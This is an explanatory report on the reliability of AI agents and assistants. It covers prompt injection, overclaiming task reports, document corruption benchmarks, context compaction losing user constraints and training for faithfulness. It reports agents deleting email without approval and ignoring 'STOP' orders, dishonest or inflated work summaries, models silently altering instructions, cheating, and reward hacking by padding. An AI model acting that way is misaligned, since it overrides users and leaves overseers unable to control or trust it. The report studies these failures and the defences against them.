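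The agent therefore still needs limits on what it can do. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends human approval for payments, data exports, access changes and destructive operations. An agent that compares blood-pressure monitors doesn't need access to Elena's email, and if it has none, no web page can trick it into forwarding her messages.

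None of this protects her from ordinary sales talk. The claim that a monitor is the best-selling model contains no instruction to the agent, so even a perfect defense against prompt injection would let it through.

### Reports that claim too much

When the agent finishes, Elena usually knows only what it tells her. Suppose it reports, "I compared the available monitors and ordered the best one." This is misleading if it looked at only five of the shop's sixty monitors, and false if the order is still waiting for payment. Both failures are realistic, since most of the models in the Microsoft market contacted only a fraction of the businesses they found, and one, Qwen3-14B, sometimes stopped before paying.

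An earlier paper by Bansal and colleagues lists what a user needs to learn after a task, including whether the agent achieved the goal and whether it changed anything else. For a purchase, Elena would want the shop's order number, the final price, the number of products the agent examined, and anything extra it signed her up for, such as a subscription or a marketing list. An order number is better evidence than the word "done" because it comes from the shop, where she can check it.

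There is little data on how often agents' reports are wrong. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency, cites a result from Anthropic's safety report on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In a test of how honestly models summarized their coding work, 4.6% of the summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. That is a large improvement, but programmers can run the code to see whether it works, while Elena has no comparable way to check her agent's claim that it found the best monitor.

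### When to ask during a task

When deciding whether to ask Elena a question in the middle of a task, the agent should weigh the disruption to her against the expected harm of a wrong guess. The disruption includes more than the time she needs to answer. Suppose she is studying, takes 20 seconds to reply, and needs another two minutes to get back into her book. If there is a 15% chance that a standard cuff won't fit her arm, and a return would take 40 minutes, guessing would take six minutes of her time on average. Asking would take two minutes and 20 seconds, so the agent should ask.

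Suppose the agent also can't tell whether she wants a monitor that connects to her phone, and that guessing would waste one minute on average. A separate interruption would take more than two minutes, so the agent shouldn't interrupt her just to ask this. But if it is already asking about the cuff, it should add the question, which takes only 20 more seconds. Agents should therefore collect their questions and ask them together, preferably before they start searching.

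Some questions come up only later, for example if the shop raises the price, so the agent can put the monitor in the basket and ask before it pays. Consumer Reports also wants its planned agent to get robust confirmation before any purchase, because money is at risk. The confirmation would be more useful if it listed the agent's guesses, such as "standard cuff, no phone connection, under €50", because Elena could correct a wrong guess without examining the product herself.

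If Elena is in an exam when the agent asks her a question, the task may stop for three hours and a good offer may expire. She can reduce this risk by giving the agent instructions in advance, such as a maximum price and permission to buy a similar model.

Lucca's inbox study gives a rough idea of how much a well-chosen question can achieve. The simple classifier sometimes labeled an email as noise and also as needing a reply or a task. When Lucca flagged these contradictions to the owner instead of ignoring the emails, five flags recovered three of the twelve important emails that the classifier had missed. The classifier had missed the other nine without contradicting itself, so they were not flagged. On a larger and deliberately harder set, nine flags recovered five of 28. Both are good results for so few interruptions. With Gemma 4 26B, two flags recovered none.

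An agent can also steer the user through its choice of questions. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) treats this as a possible route for commercial influence and tests it with simulated shoppers. For example, a shop's agent could ask Elena whether she wants a monitor with a large color display, a phone connection and a travel case, but never ask about her budget. Each question sounds helpful, but her honest answers would lead to an expensive monitor. She can guard against this by stating her budget and main requirements first.

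## Damaged documents and forgotten instructions in long tasks

An agent can buy a blood-pressure monitor in a few minutes, and Elena's budget is still in its prompt at checkout. In a longer job, such as maintaining a document for months or clearing ten thousand emails, the system handles the same material many times. If each edit preserved 99% of what was still correct, 82% of a document would be correct after twenty edits and 37% after a hundred. The system can also lose parts of the user's instructions if it repeatedly summarizes its own history.

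Belem and colleagues saw losses build up when Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased radiology reports. Errors in an edited file can be harder to notice because someone who asks for one change has no reason to reread the rest.

### The round-trip test

To measure the damage from an edit, a tester normally needs a correct version for comparison, which someone has to write. A round-trip test avoids this by applying an edit and then its inverse, so the tester can compare the result with the original. Suppose Elena keeps an alphabetical list of her mother's twelve medicines. She asks an assistant to split it into morning, midday and evening lists, and later to merge them back into one alphabetical list. If a medicine has disappeared, or 3 mg of warfarin has become 5 mg, the assistant has damaged the list.

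Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, built a benchmark called DELEGATE-52 on this idea. They collected real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, cooking, crystallography and Python programming, and wrote pairs of opposite instructions for each document. One pair splits a nonprofit's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files in date order. If *s* is the original document and M is the model, a round trip consists of

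*t* = M(*s*, forward instruction), then *ŝ* = M(*t*, backward instruction)

Each step runs in a new session, so the model can't look up the original when it reverses the edit. Ten round trips in a row make 20 interactions. The reconstruction score after *k* interactions is

RS@*k* = sim(*s*, *ŝ*)

where *ŝ* is now the document after *k*/2 round trips, and sim is 1 if it still has the same content as the original. The researchers wrote a separate similarity function for every field. For recipes, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg costs nothing, but changing it to 800 g costs a lot. General measures of similarity, including a judge model, agreed only moderately with these functions.

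The test misses some mistakes. If the assistant puts an evening tablet in the morning list, merging the lists hides the error, even though Elena's mother might already have taken the tablet at the wrong time. A model could also get a perfect score by leaving the document unchanged, so the researchers checked that the models attempted the edits.

### What 20 interactions did to the documents

The table shows average scores out of 100 for six of the 19 models. The last column shows the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

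| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The three best models lost about 25 points on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50. The score gives more weight to changes that matter, so a single wrong quantity can lower it a lot. The 25-point loss, which Laban and colleagues describe as corrupting 25% of document content, therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of the words were wrong.

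Most of the damage came from a few bad round trips, though the averages make it look gradual. Losses of 10 points or more made up over 80% of the total for every model. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6.5% of runs had a loss that large in the first round trip, and 38% had one by the tenth. So a user who stops checking after finding nothing wrong in the first edit could easily miss a later one that ruins the document. The strongest models also tended to corrupt items rather than delete them, and Elena would probably find a wrong dose harder to spot than a missing medicine.

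Python was the main exception. Seventeen of the 19 models scored at least 98 on Python files after 20 interactions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields. Developers can train models on code by running it to see whether it works, but most other documents can't be checked this way. An assistant's reliability with code is therefore weak evidence that it will be reliable with other documents, such as a ledger.

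Scores fell with longer documents and longer jobs. After 20 interactions, GPT-5.4 scored 91 with documents of about 1,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) and 60 with documents of 10,000 tokens. After 100 interactions with the usual documents, its score had fallen below 60 and it was still losing content. The main test also gave models several related but irrelevant documents, and removing them raised GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5 to 77.8.

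Laban and colleagues then gave four GPT models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. Final scores fell by another 6 points on average, and by 3 for GPT-5.4. But a model that uses the file-writing tool still has to write out the whole file, and the models did this more often than they ran code. The result is therefore weak evidence against tools that replace one passage and leave the rest of the file unchanged.

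### What the test leaves open

The researchers work at Microsoft, and after the paper attracted attention, Microsoft Research published a clarification in May 2026, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and reports losses of roughly 19–34% for strong models over 20 interactions, but less than 1% for Python. The benchmark does not measure whether users complete their work or are satisfied with it. Its simple tools also do not represent commercial products, which can add checking steps and specialized software.

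These are fair points, since few people would let an assistant restructure a document twenty times without looking at it. However, the clarification doesn't measure how much the extra checks help. It shows that the 25% figure is not an estimate of everyday damage, but it doesn't provide such an estimate.

Newer models have replaced all the leading ones in the table and may do much better. The version of GPT-5.4 tested came only 16 months after the version of GPT-4o, and it scored almost five times as high. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) provides the closest evidence on more recent systems. It tested three AI products on single editing tasks in spreadsheets, slides and text documents. One was OpenAI's Codex, labelled "gpt-6-sol" in the test records from September 2026. It made the requested change in all 50 easy tasks, but in eight of them it also made a hidden worksheet visible.

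Each of the 50 hard tasks involved a spreadsheet, a slide deck and a text document. Codex delivered valid files in 49, but neither it nor the other two products met every requirement on any of the 50. Strict scoring partly explains this result, because one failed check fails the whole task, and some checks may reject a legitimate alternative. But some of the errors were clearly serious. In a medium-difficulty task, a product called WorkBuddy correctly changed a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance but dropped the condition that the invoice had to comply with the rules. A company that relied on the new text might pay an invoice it should have rejected.

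These tasks show that a newer system can still make changes nobody asked for. Because they were single tasks, we can't tell from them how fast damage builds up with current models.

### How context compaction works

An agent can also lose the instructions it is working under. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In a long task, the user's messages, the model's replies and the results from its tools gradually fill it. Context compaction replaces this history with a shorter summary so that the model can continue. It typically works like this:

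1. The agent software counts the tokens in the history after each turn.
2. When the count reaches a set share of the limit, the software pauses the task.
3. It sends the history to a language model, usually the one doing the task, and asks for a summary.
4. It removes the old history and starts again with the system prompt (the developer's general instructions), the summary and a request to continue.
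5. When the new history grows too long, it repeats the process, and the next summary is partly a summary of a summary.

If ℓ(*H*) is the length of the history, *L* is the limit and *α* is the chosen share, compaction starts when

ℓ(*H*) ≥ *αL*

An agent with a limit of 128,000 tokens that summarizes its history at 80% of that limit does so at 102,400 tokens. Most agent software waits until 90–95%, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested histories of about 100,000 tokens with summaries on the order of 500 tokens, or half a percent of the original.

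Suppose Elena tells her agent, "Go through my inbox and suggest what to delete, but don't delete anything until I confirm." Three thousand emails later, the software compacts the history to this:

> Goal: clean up the inbox by deleting promotional mail. Reviewed 3,000 of 10,000 messages. Next: continue with older messages.

This is a good progress report, but it omits her side constraint and turns a request for suggestions into a request for deletion. The model can no longer check the original message, and nothing in the report shows that anything is missing.

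The wording of the request for a summary affects which information the summary keeps. A standard request from Anthropic calls for the current state, next steps and lessons learned. The open-source assistant OpenClaw uses one with a separate heading for constraints and preferences. A model can fill in this heading and still miss an instruction given three thousand emails earlier.

### Summer Yue's inbox

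The best-known case also involved OpenClaw. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, asked it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to." In posts that Willison (2026) republished, she wrote that this had worked well with a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction.

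The agent then began deleting her mail in bulk. Her screenshot shows that she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" within about two minutes, while the agent carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

Yue's explanation is plausible, but it is her own account, and the posts don't include the summary that would confirm it. Compaction also explains only part of what happened, because her orders to stop were new messages that couldn't have been lost in an earlier summary. Perhaps the software didn't pass them to the model while it was busy, or the model ignored them. Either way, preserving her first instruction might have prevented the deletions, but it wouldn't have made the agent stop when she told it to.

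### A controlled version of the inbox case

Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b. They asked it to suggest deletions and told it not to act until the user said so. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it using OpenClaw's summary prompt. They then sent the agent a scripted message, such as "continue", that did not permit any deletions.

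In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. Afterward, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number fell to 13.

The prompt to continue came only after compaction, so some of the deletions might have happened without any summary. But the summaries themselves offer a useful comparison. Only 25 of the 100 kept the instruction, and 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions were among the 75 that had lost it. The overall rate therefore breaks down as

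*D* = *r* × *d*(kept) + (1 − *r*) × *d*(lost) = 0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × 37% ≈ 30%

where *r* is the share of summaries that kept the instruction and *d* is the share of sessions with a deletion in each group. Losing the instruction made a deletion far more likely, though most agents that had lost it still deleted nothing. The 8% represents only two sessions, so it is a very rough estimate, but it suggests that an agent can have the instruction in its summary and still break it.

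Restating the instruction still left 13 violations, probably for a similar reason. The agent still had the old summary, which could describe the task as deleting mail. The user would also have to know when to repeat the instruction, and Yue found out about the compaction only after her emails had started to disappear.

### Which instructions disappear

Wang and colleagues also built a larger test called CONPACT. They wrote 15 side constraints, added each to 50 long histories in each of three settings (chat, tool use and research), and checked whether it survived compaction. On average, only 17% did. GPT-5.4-mini kept up to 98% in one setting but as few as 6.7% in another. Compacting a conversation by keeping only its last five turns preserved almost none.

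Retention was much higher with shorter histories, reaching about 90% at 10,000 tokens in the tool-use setting. Users can also improve retention a little by placing an instruction late in the conversation or marking it as important. With one of the compaction methods, introducing the instruction with "This is an important constraint:" raised retention in the tool-use setting from 24% to 38%, which is still too low to rely on for an instruction that protects someone's email.

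The 17% figure may overstate the problem. Each chat history joined about 128 separate conversations on similar topics, so a summarizer could reasonably assume that a rule from the first conversation no longer applied. But retention was also low in research sessions that weren't joined together this way, and no method kept more than 28.6% of 126 instructions people had written in real software projects.

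Salle and colleagues found much higher retention in 44 real programming sessions with an AI agent. Of 269 instructions users gave before compaction, 81% survived in the next summary. With a different judge model, the figure was about 75%. The difference from CONPACT is unsurprising because the programming sessions used other models and software, and many of the instructions described the product itself.

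What the summaries dropped was far from random:

| Kind of instruction | Share lost |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

Instructions about how to work and what to leave alone therefore disappeared about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Elena's request to wait for her approval is the kind of instruction that disappeared more often, so the 81% average would make her too confident that her agent would remember it.

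### Why success on the task hides the loss

An agent's task score can stay high even when it loses the rules it was given. Salle and colleagues tested this by varying how often an agent had to compact its history while reproducing research papers or rebuilding software. The GPT models compacted an average of 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest compaction threshold and two times or fewer at the highest. Task scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose context windows hold about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex has a smaller window, and its score on the research papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 when it compacted more often, but its score on the software stayed roughly level.

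In the software tasks, the agent received a program that it could run but not read, and had to write new code that behaved the same way. It had three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary had lost about one of these rules and the tenth had lost about two, even though the request for a summary explicitly called for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per compaction, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. Some of the increase between the first and tenth summaries may reflect which models compacted most often.

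After compaction, the agent could reopen its unfinished code and see what was left to do, but the rules existed only in the conversation. Once one summary left them out, every later summary did too. The tests checked whether the new program behaved correctly, which it could do even if the agent had broken the rules. An agent that forgot the ban on the internet could even have downloaded the original code and received a better score.

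Salle and colleagues saw agents cheat, but the cheating began before the first compaction, so rules lost in summaries can't explain why it started. An agent that was already breaking a rule may also have had little reason to include it in the summary. The experiment is good evidence that summaries omit rules, but it doesn't show how much misconduct this causes.

Task scores fall when the agent's progress exists only in its history. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) selected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, then had newer models compress the history to about 10% of its length partway through. The agent completed only 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best summarizer, Claude Opus 5. Some of these failures may have had other causes, because the agent could take only as many steps as it had in one earlier successful run.

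In web research, where the agent's findings existed only in the conversation, its success rate fell from 53% when compaction came a quarter of the way through the task to 35% when it came three-quarters of the way through. In programming, later compaction raised the success rate from 64% to 86%, because more of the work was already in files. Some summaries also misled the agent through certainty distortion, turning tentative evidence into settled conclusions, so it stopped too early.

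A developer who tests compaction only on programming tasks will therefore see it only where it works best. Elena's inbox offers less protection, because the emails are still there after compaction but her instruction to wait is gone.

### Storing instructions separately

The most direct remedy is to keep side constraints out of the summary altogether. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and copy any side constraint to a separate list. After compaction, the software added the list to the summary unchanged:

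New context = summary + list of constraints

The list kept 90–95% of the constraints in the three settings, while the summaries alone kept 1–12%. When a model had to choose between a reply that followed the constraint and one that broke it, the share of correct choices rose from about 54%, barely above chance, to 93–96%. Reading the user's messages took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens. Asking the summarizer to preserve every constraint also helped, but the summaries still kept less than 40% of constraints in chats.

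A simpler version needs no second model. An app could store Elena's standing instructions in the system prompt, which compaction leaves unchanged in the software that Salle and colleagues used. This would suit a permanent rule such as "never delete email without asking", but it would be less convenient for an instruction that applies only to this afternoon's work, because she would have to remember to remove it.

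The automatic list can also keep outdated instructions. Suppose Elena reviews the suggestions and says, "Fine, delete the coupons." If the list still contains only "delete nothing until I confirm", the agent may refuse or ask again. It would be worse if the list kept her permission after she had changed her mind. *Governance-State Corruption in Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a test of damaged records in agents' stored memory, found that outdated entries did the most harm for models from all six providers, though the scores came from an automatic method that nobody had independently validated. The list should therefore record when each instruction began and what would end it, and Elena should be able to see and edit it.

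Even with a perfect list of instructions, a model may not follow them. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models 145 clear and lawful business instructions, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 silently weakened or changed the instruction in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, compared with 5.8% for the other 13 models combined. The models hadn't forgotten the instructions, which were in the prompt. These were drafting tasks, so the figures don't predict how often an agent would delete mail against orders.

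### Approval and limits outside the model

An approval gate enforces the permission requirement in software. When the agent tries to delete an email, the program holds the request until Elena presses a button, even if the agent has lost, misread or chosen to override her instruction. In the inbox experiment, 30 sessions had unauthorized deletions. A gate on every deletion would have prevented them all, whatever the summaries contained.

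But the gate has to cover every way the agent can take the action. Yue's agent deleted mail by running commands on her computer, so a confirmation button in her email app might not have stopped it. It is safer to limit the agent's permissions on the email account itself, for example by letting it label and archive messages but not delete them. The agent should also have only the permissions its job requires. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that an agent asked only to renumber pages, which doesn't require permission to delete files, also deleted a year of lecture notes.

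The approval request must show what the agent will do. If the agent asks to delete "200 promotional emails" and one of them is from the clinic, Elena's approval offers little protection unless she can see the list. Asking her to approve each deletion separately wouldn't help either, because she will soon start pressing the button without reading, as OpenAI has warned. One list with doubtful items at the top, and a trash folder that keeps deleted emails for a month, would probably protect her better.

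The same approach can protect documents. *RevGuard* (2026) describes software that defines which parts of a document an AI may change and ties that permission to the exact version the user previewed. In a stress test with deliberately introduced faults, none got through, compared with more than a hundred in each test package when the system used coarser edits. *PatchWrite* (2026) limits an AI to a small part of a manuscript and checks the result before saving it. In a test, this preserved the surrounding material, while rewriting whole sections did not. However, the test used short articles and prepared edits, so a live model's own edits could cause other problems.

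If the assistant can change only the line for warfarin, it can't damage the entries for the other eleven medicines on Elena's list. It can still write the wrong dose on that line, and software that checks only where the change was made will accept the error. An approval gate can stop a deletion, but it can't enforce an instruction such as "read the whole thread before you suggest anything", because no single action breaks it. Elena still depends on the model to remember and follow instructions like that.

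## Training models to preserve meaning

Repeating an instruction, or storing it outside the conversation, helps only if the model tends to follow what it reads. That tendency comes mainly from post-training, the stage that turns a text-predicting model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers in which a person or program has marked one as better. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

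### Why ordinary training can reward infidelity

Suppose a rater compares two summaries of a ten-page report on a drug trial. In one, the drug "reduces pain"; in the other, it "may have reduced pain in this small trial". The rater can judge in seconds which summary reads better, but would have to read the whole report to find out which is faithful. If raters often choose the first summary, a model trained on their choices learns to drop the hedge.

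Some developers use even weaker signals. *Leveraging Generative Models for Real-Time Query-Driven Text Summarization in Large-Scale Web Search* (2025) describes a search system that showed users two summaries of a page and used their clicks to infer which was better. People usually click before reading the page, so they can't be judging whether the summary matches it.

There is good evidence that training for approval can make a model more misleading. After researchers trained a model on feedback in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of its answers received the top rating, a 48% increase. But in a marketplace test, the model also made more unverified claims and used more weasel words, empty rhetoric and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). The test did not compare outputs with a source text, so it is only indirect evidence about fidelity.

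Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, measured fidelity at each stage of training. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in the central claim. One version agreed with what models tend to believe and the other contradicted it, for example with a health myth. Models then summarized both. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. The faithfulness gap is

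Gap = faithful summaries of agreeing documents (%) − faithful summaries of contradicting documents (%)

A model that reports every claim as written has a gap of zero. The gap was small after supervised fine-tuning and much larger after preference training:

| Model | Gap after supervised fine-tuning | Gap after preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 points | 26.1 points |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 points | 31.2 points |
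| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 points | 11.3 points |

The errors also became harder to see. When Tulu 3 70B summarized documents on safety topics that contradicted its beliefs, the share of summaries that stated the opposite of the source without flagging the change rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. The false documents looked like reports of large scientific studies, which probably made the problem worse. On 328 real posts containing health misinformation, seven models were unfaithful in 37% to 46% of cases, but they mostly softened the claims and almost never reversed them.

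The cause is less certain. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that preference data mark faithful summaries of harmful claims as the worse answer. But when they tested such summaries with the reward model for Tulu 3, which predicts which answer raters would prefer, it scored the faithful one higher in 78.6% of pairs on safety topics, compared with 97.4% on subjective topics. A second way of pairing the summaries gave a different result. Removing safety data from a new training run reduced the gap on safety topics by 7.5 points, but the overall gap fell only from 21.8 to 20.2. Safety training explains part of the problem, and the researchers can't say whether the rest comes from the preference data or the training method.

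Models may lose hedges because raters like confidence, but this is still a conjecture. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues for it, and *Epistemic Traps* (2026) builds a mathematical theory on the assumption that reward models can favor fluent falsehoods. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) cites earlier findings that human preference data often don't reflect factual errors, even when the instructions tell raters to consider them. These findings make the conjecture plausible, but to confirm it, researchers would have to train the same model twice, once with raters who check the source and once with raters who don't, and compare how many hedges each version loses.

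### Fine-tuning on checked examples

The simplest remedy is to collect sources together with outputs that someone has checked, and train the model to reproduce those outputs. If *x* is the source with its instruction and *y* is the checked output, the loss is

Loss = −Σₜ log π(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁ … *yₜ*₋₁)

where π is the probability that the model gives to each fragment *yₜ* after the ones before it. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write the checked text.

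Every fragment counts equally in this sum. In a forty-word summary, "may" is one word, so a model can learn the length, tone and layout of the examples and still drop the hedge, because dropping it barely changes the sum. The examples also never show the model that "interacts" would have been a mistake. And if the people who wrote the examples added facts from their own knowledge, the model learns to add facts too.

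Developers can concentrate training on the words that matter, as *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) does for summaries. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) uses a related method for reasoning. It keeps a model's own text up to the error and trains the model on an editor's replacement for the faulty passage. A developer could do the same with a summary that is correct except for one missing condition.

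Plain fine-tuning seems to help a little. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), it raised one small reasoning model's average faithfulness score on five question-answering datasets from 66.2 to 69.7, and its accuracy from 44.9 to 47.3. The faithfulness score measures how well the model's reasoning kept to a given passage, which is related to summarizing but easier to check.

### Preference pairs that differ in one commitment

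Preference training can show the model an error next to its correction. For Elena's email from the clinic, the better output could be "The antibiotic may, in some patients, interact with your tablets" and the worse one "The antibiotic interacts with your tablets".

The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Its loss is

Loss = −E[log σ(β × {log [π(*y*⁺|*x*) ÷ π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)] − log [π(*y*⁻|*x*) ÷ π₀(*y*⁻|*x*)]})]

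*y*⁺ is the better output and *y*⁻ the worse one, π is the model in training, and π₀ is a frozen copy from before this stage. Each ratio measures how much more or less likely an output has become during this stage. The function σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and E is the average over all pairs. The constant β controls how close the model stays to the frozen copy.

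Before training, π and π₀ are the same, so the difference is zero, σ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the hedged sentence and halves that of the confident one. The difference is then log 4, or about 1.39. If β is 1, the loss falls to 0.22. If β is 0.1, it falls only to 0.63, so training keeps pushing the two probabilities apart and moves the model further from its starting point.

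The loss depends only on the difference, so it would be the same as in the example if the hedged sentence became half as likely and the confident one an eighth as likely. The model would then write the hedged sentence less often than before. Developers should therefore check what the model actually writes.

Training pairs whose outputs differ in only one commitment help because the words before the first difference have the same probability in both outputs and cancel out. If the better summary were also longer and more polite, the model might learn to write long, polite summaries. Ye and colleagues built such pairs automatically. They took the two most likely summaries that a model found for the same text, which usually differ by only a few words, and scored both with two imperfect metrics. They kept a pair only if both metrics favored the same summary. They report consistent gains in factual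 consistency for four models, and the smallest came close to much larger models.

The filter removes errors only if the metrics make different mistakes. If both score "interacts" slightly above "may interact", the pair passes and the model learns to drop "may". The summaries were also single sentences, averaging 23 words for news and 31 for Reddit posts, so the results may not hold for long documents.

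The better output in most pairs may also just be the shorter one, because it has fewer claims to get wrong. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026), which deals with summaries of patient records, keeps a pair only if the two outputs contain a similar number of claims. This prevents the model from minimizing the loss merely by writing less.

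Zahraei and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether better preference pairs improve fidelity. They rebuilt their preference data so that faithful summaries of contradicting documents were always the better answer, then repeated only that stage of training. The gap fell from 21.6 points to 10.7, a large improvement from changing only the labels. About half of the gap remained, perhaps because supervised fine-tuning had already produced much of it.

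### Scoring a summary with ten commitments

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each output, and support and coverage are obvious candidates. Suppose a letter from Elena's hospital contains ten commitments that matter to her, including "Do not take ibuprofen with these tablets." Output A states two commitments, both correct. Output B states nine, eight of them correct, but omits the ibuprofen warning. Output C states seven, all correct, including the warning.

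A common way to combine the two fractions is their harmonic mean, F1:

F1 = 2 × support × coverage ÷ (support + coverage)

| Output | Support | Coverage | F1 | Has the ibuprofen warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/10 = 0.20 | 0.33 | No |
| B | 8/9 = 0.89 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 0.84 | No |
| C | 7/7 = 1.00 | 7/10 = 0.70 | 0.82 | Yes |

A reward for support alone ranks A above B, so a model trained on it learns to say very little. F1 corrects this by scoring B far above A. But it also scores B slightly above C, even though B could send Elena back to hospital.

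Weighting commitments by importance can fix this example. If the warning counts as much as ten ordinary commitments, the total is 19. B's weighted coverage is then 8/19, or 0.42, and C's is 16/19, or 0.84. With support unchanged, B's F1 falls to 0.57 and C's rises to 0.91. However, someone has to set the weights for millions of training documents, and the right weight depends on the reader. For example, the warning matters much more if Elena takes ibuprofen for her back every day.

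Output A has a close counterpart in practice. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained the same small Llama model with five published methods and asked each version to write biographies. The version trained with FAITH, which rewards short correct answers, had the highest share of supported claims, 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the untrained model. But it made an average of 0.6 claims per biography, while the untrained model made 27.6.

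### Rewards from entailment and question answering

A program can measure support automatically by splitting the output into sentences and checking each one against the source with an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another. It can estimate coverage by writing questions about the source and having another model answer them from the output alone. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) applies a variant of the coverage method to education. A model summarizes how a student has answered past questions, and its reward depends on how well a second model can predict the student's answers from the summary.

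A question-based reward covers only what the questions ask. If nobody asks about ibuprofen, the model can drop the warning for free.

Many of these systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or something similar. The model writes several outputs for the same source, and training makes each more or less likely according to its advantage:

*Aⱼ* = *rⱼ* − average reward of the group

If four outputs earn rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, the average is 0.8, so training makes the first output more likely and the last less likely, and leaves the other two alone. Comparing outputs with their average can't correct an error they all share. If all four drop the word "may", their rewards fall by the same amount, and each one's difference from the average stays the same.

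Rewarding only the final result can reduce fidelity. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a reward for correct medical answers raised the correctness score by 0.60 but lowered the score for factual support by 0.43. The overall score rose from 3.42 to 3.65, so a developer who checked only the overall score would have missed the decline. Adding a reward for faithfulness raised factual support from 2.82 to 4.55 and left correctness almost unchanged. This is encouraging, but the task was answering medical questions from evidence, and a translator or summarizer might face a harder trade-off.

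*Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) took the opposite approach in content moderation. It rewarded a summary of a post whenever a second model used it to reach the right decision, and left out an optional term for faithfulness. The researchers found that this reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, was enough to keep summaries faithful. But the reward can't guarantee faithfulness. If a post breaks the rules for some other reason, a summary that invents a threat still leads to the right decision. A human moderator who relied on that summary would give the post's author the wrong reason for the decision.

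### How models exploit the score

Reward hacking means raising the score without doing what the developer wanted. A model doesn't need to understand the scoring program to do this, since training reinforces any habit that scores well.

Copying is one such habit. An entailment checker will usually accept a sentence taken straight from the source, even if it is about parking. One of the methods that Amatya and colleagues studied, FactGRPO, includes the term

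*S* ÷ (1 + *T*)

where *T* is the number of claims and *S* the number that evidence supports. The 1 in the denominator gives longer outputs a small advantage, so Output B scores 8/10, or 0.80, and Output A only 2/3, or 0.67. But if B added ten correct sentences about parking and visiting hours, its score would rise to 18/20, or 0.90. The full reward also has a term for relevance, but it had little effect.

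When Amatya and colleagues trained a model with this reward, 36% of its biographies contained true but irrelevant claims, and biographies with more such claims scored higher under the reward. The experiment doesn't show that the reward taught the model to pad, because the other methods that produced long answers padded at least as often. The run also used only a tenth of the published amount of training.

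*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* describes training a model with a reward for each sentence of its reasoning, +1 if a checker found that the given passage supported the sentence and −1 if not. The model learned to write steps that were correct but added no information, so the researchers had to penalize them.

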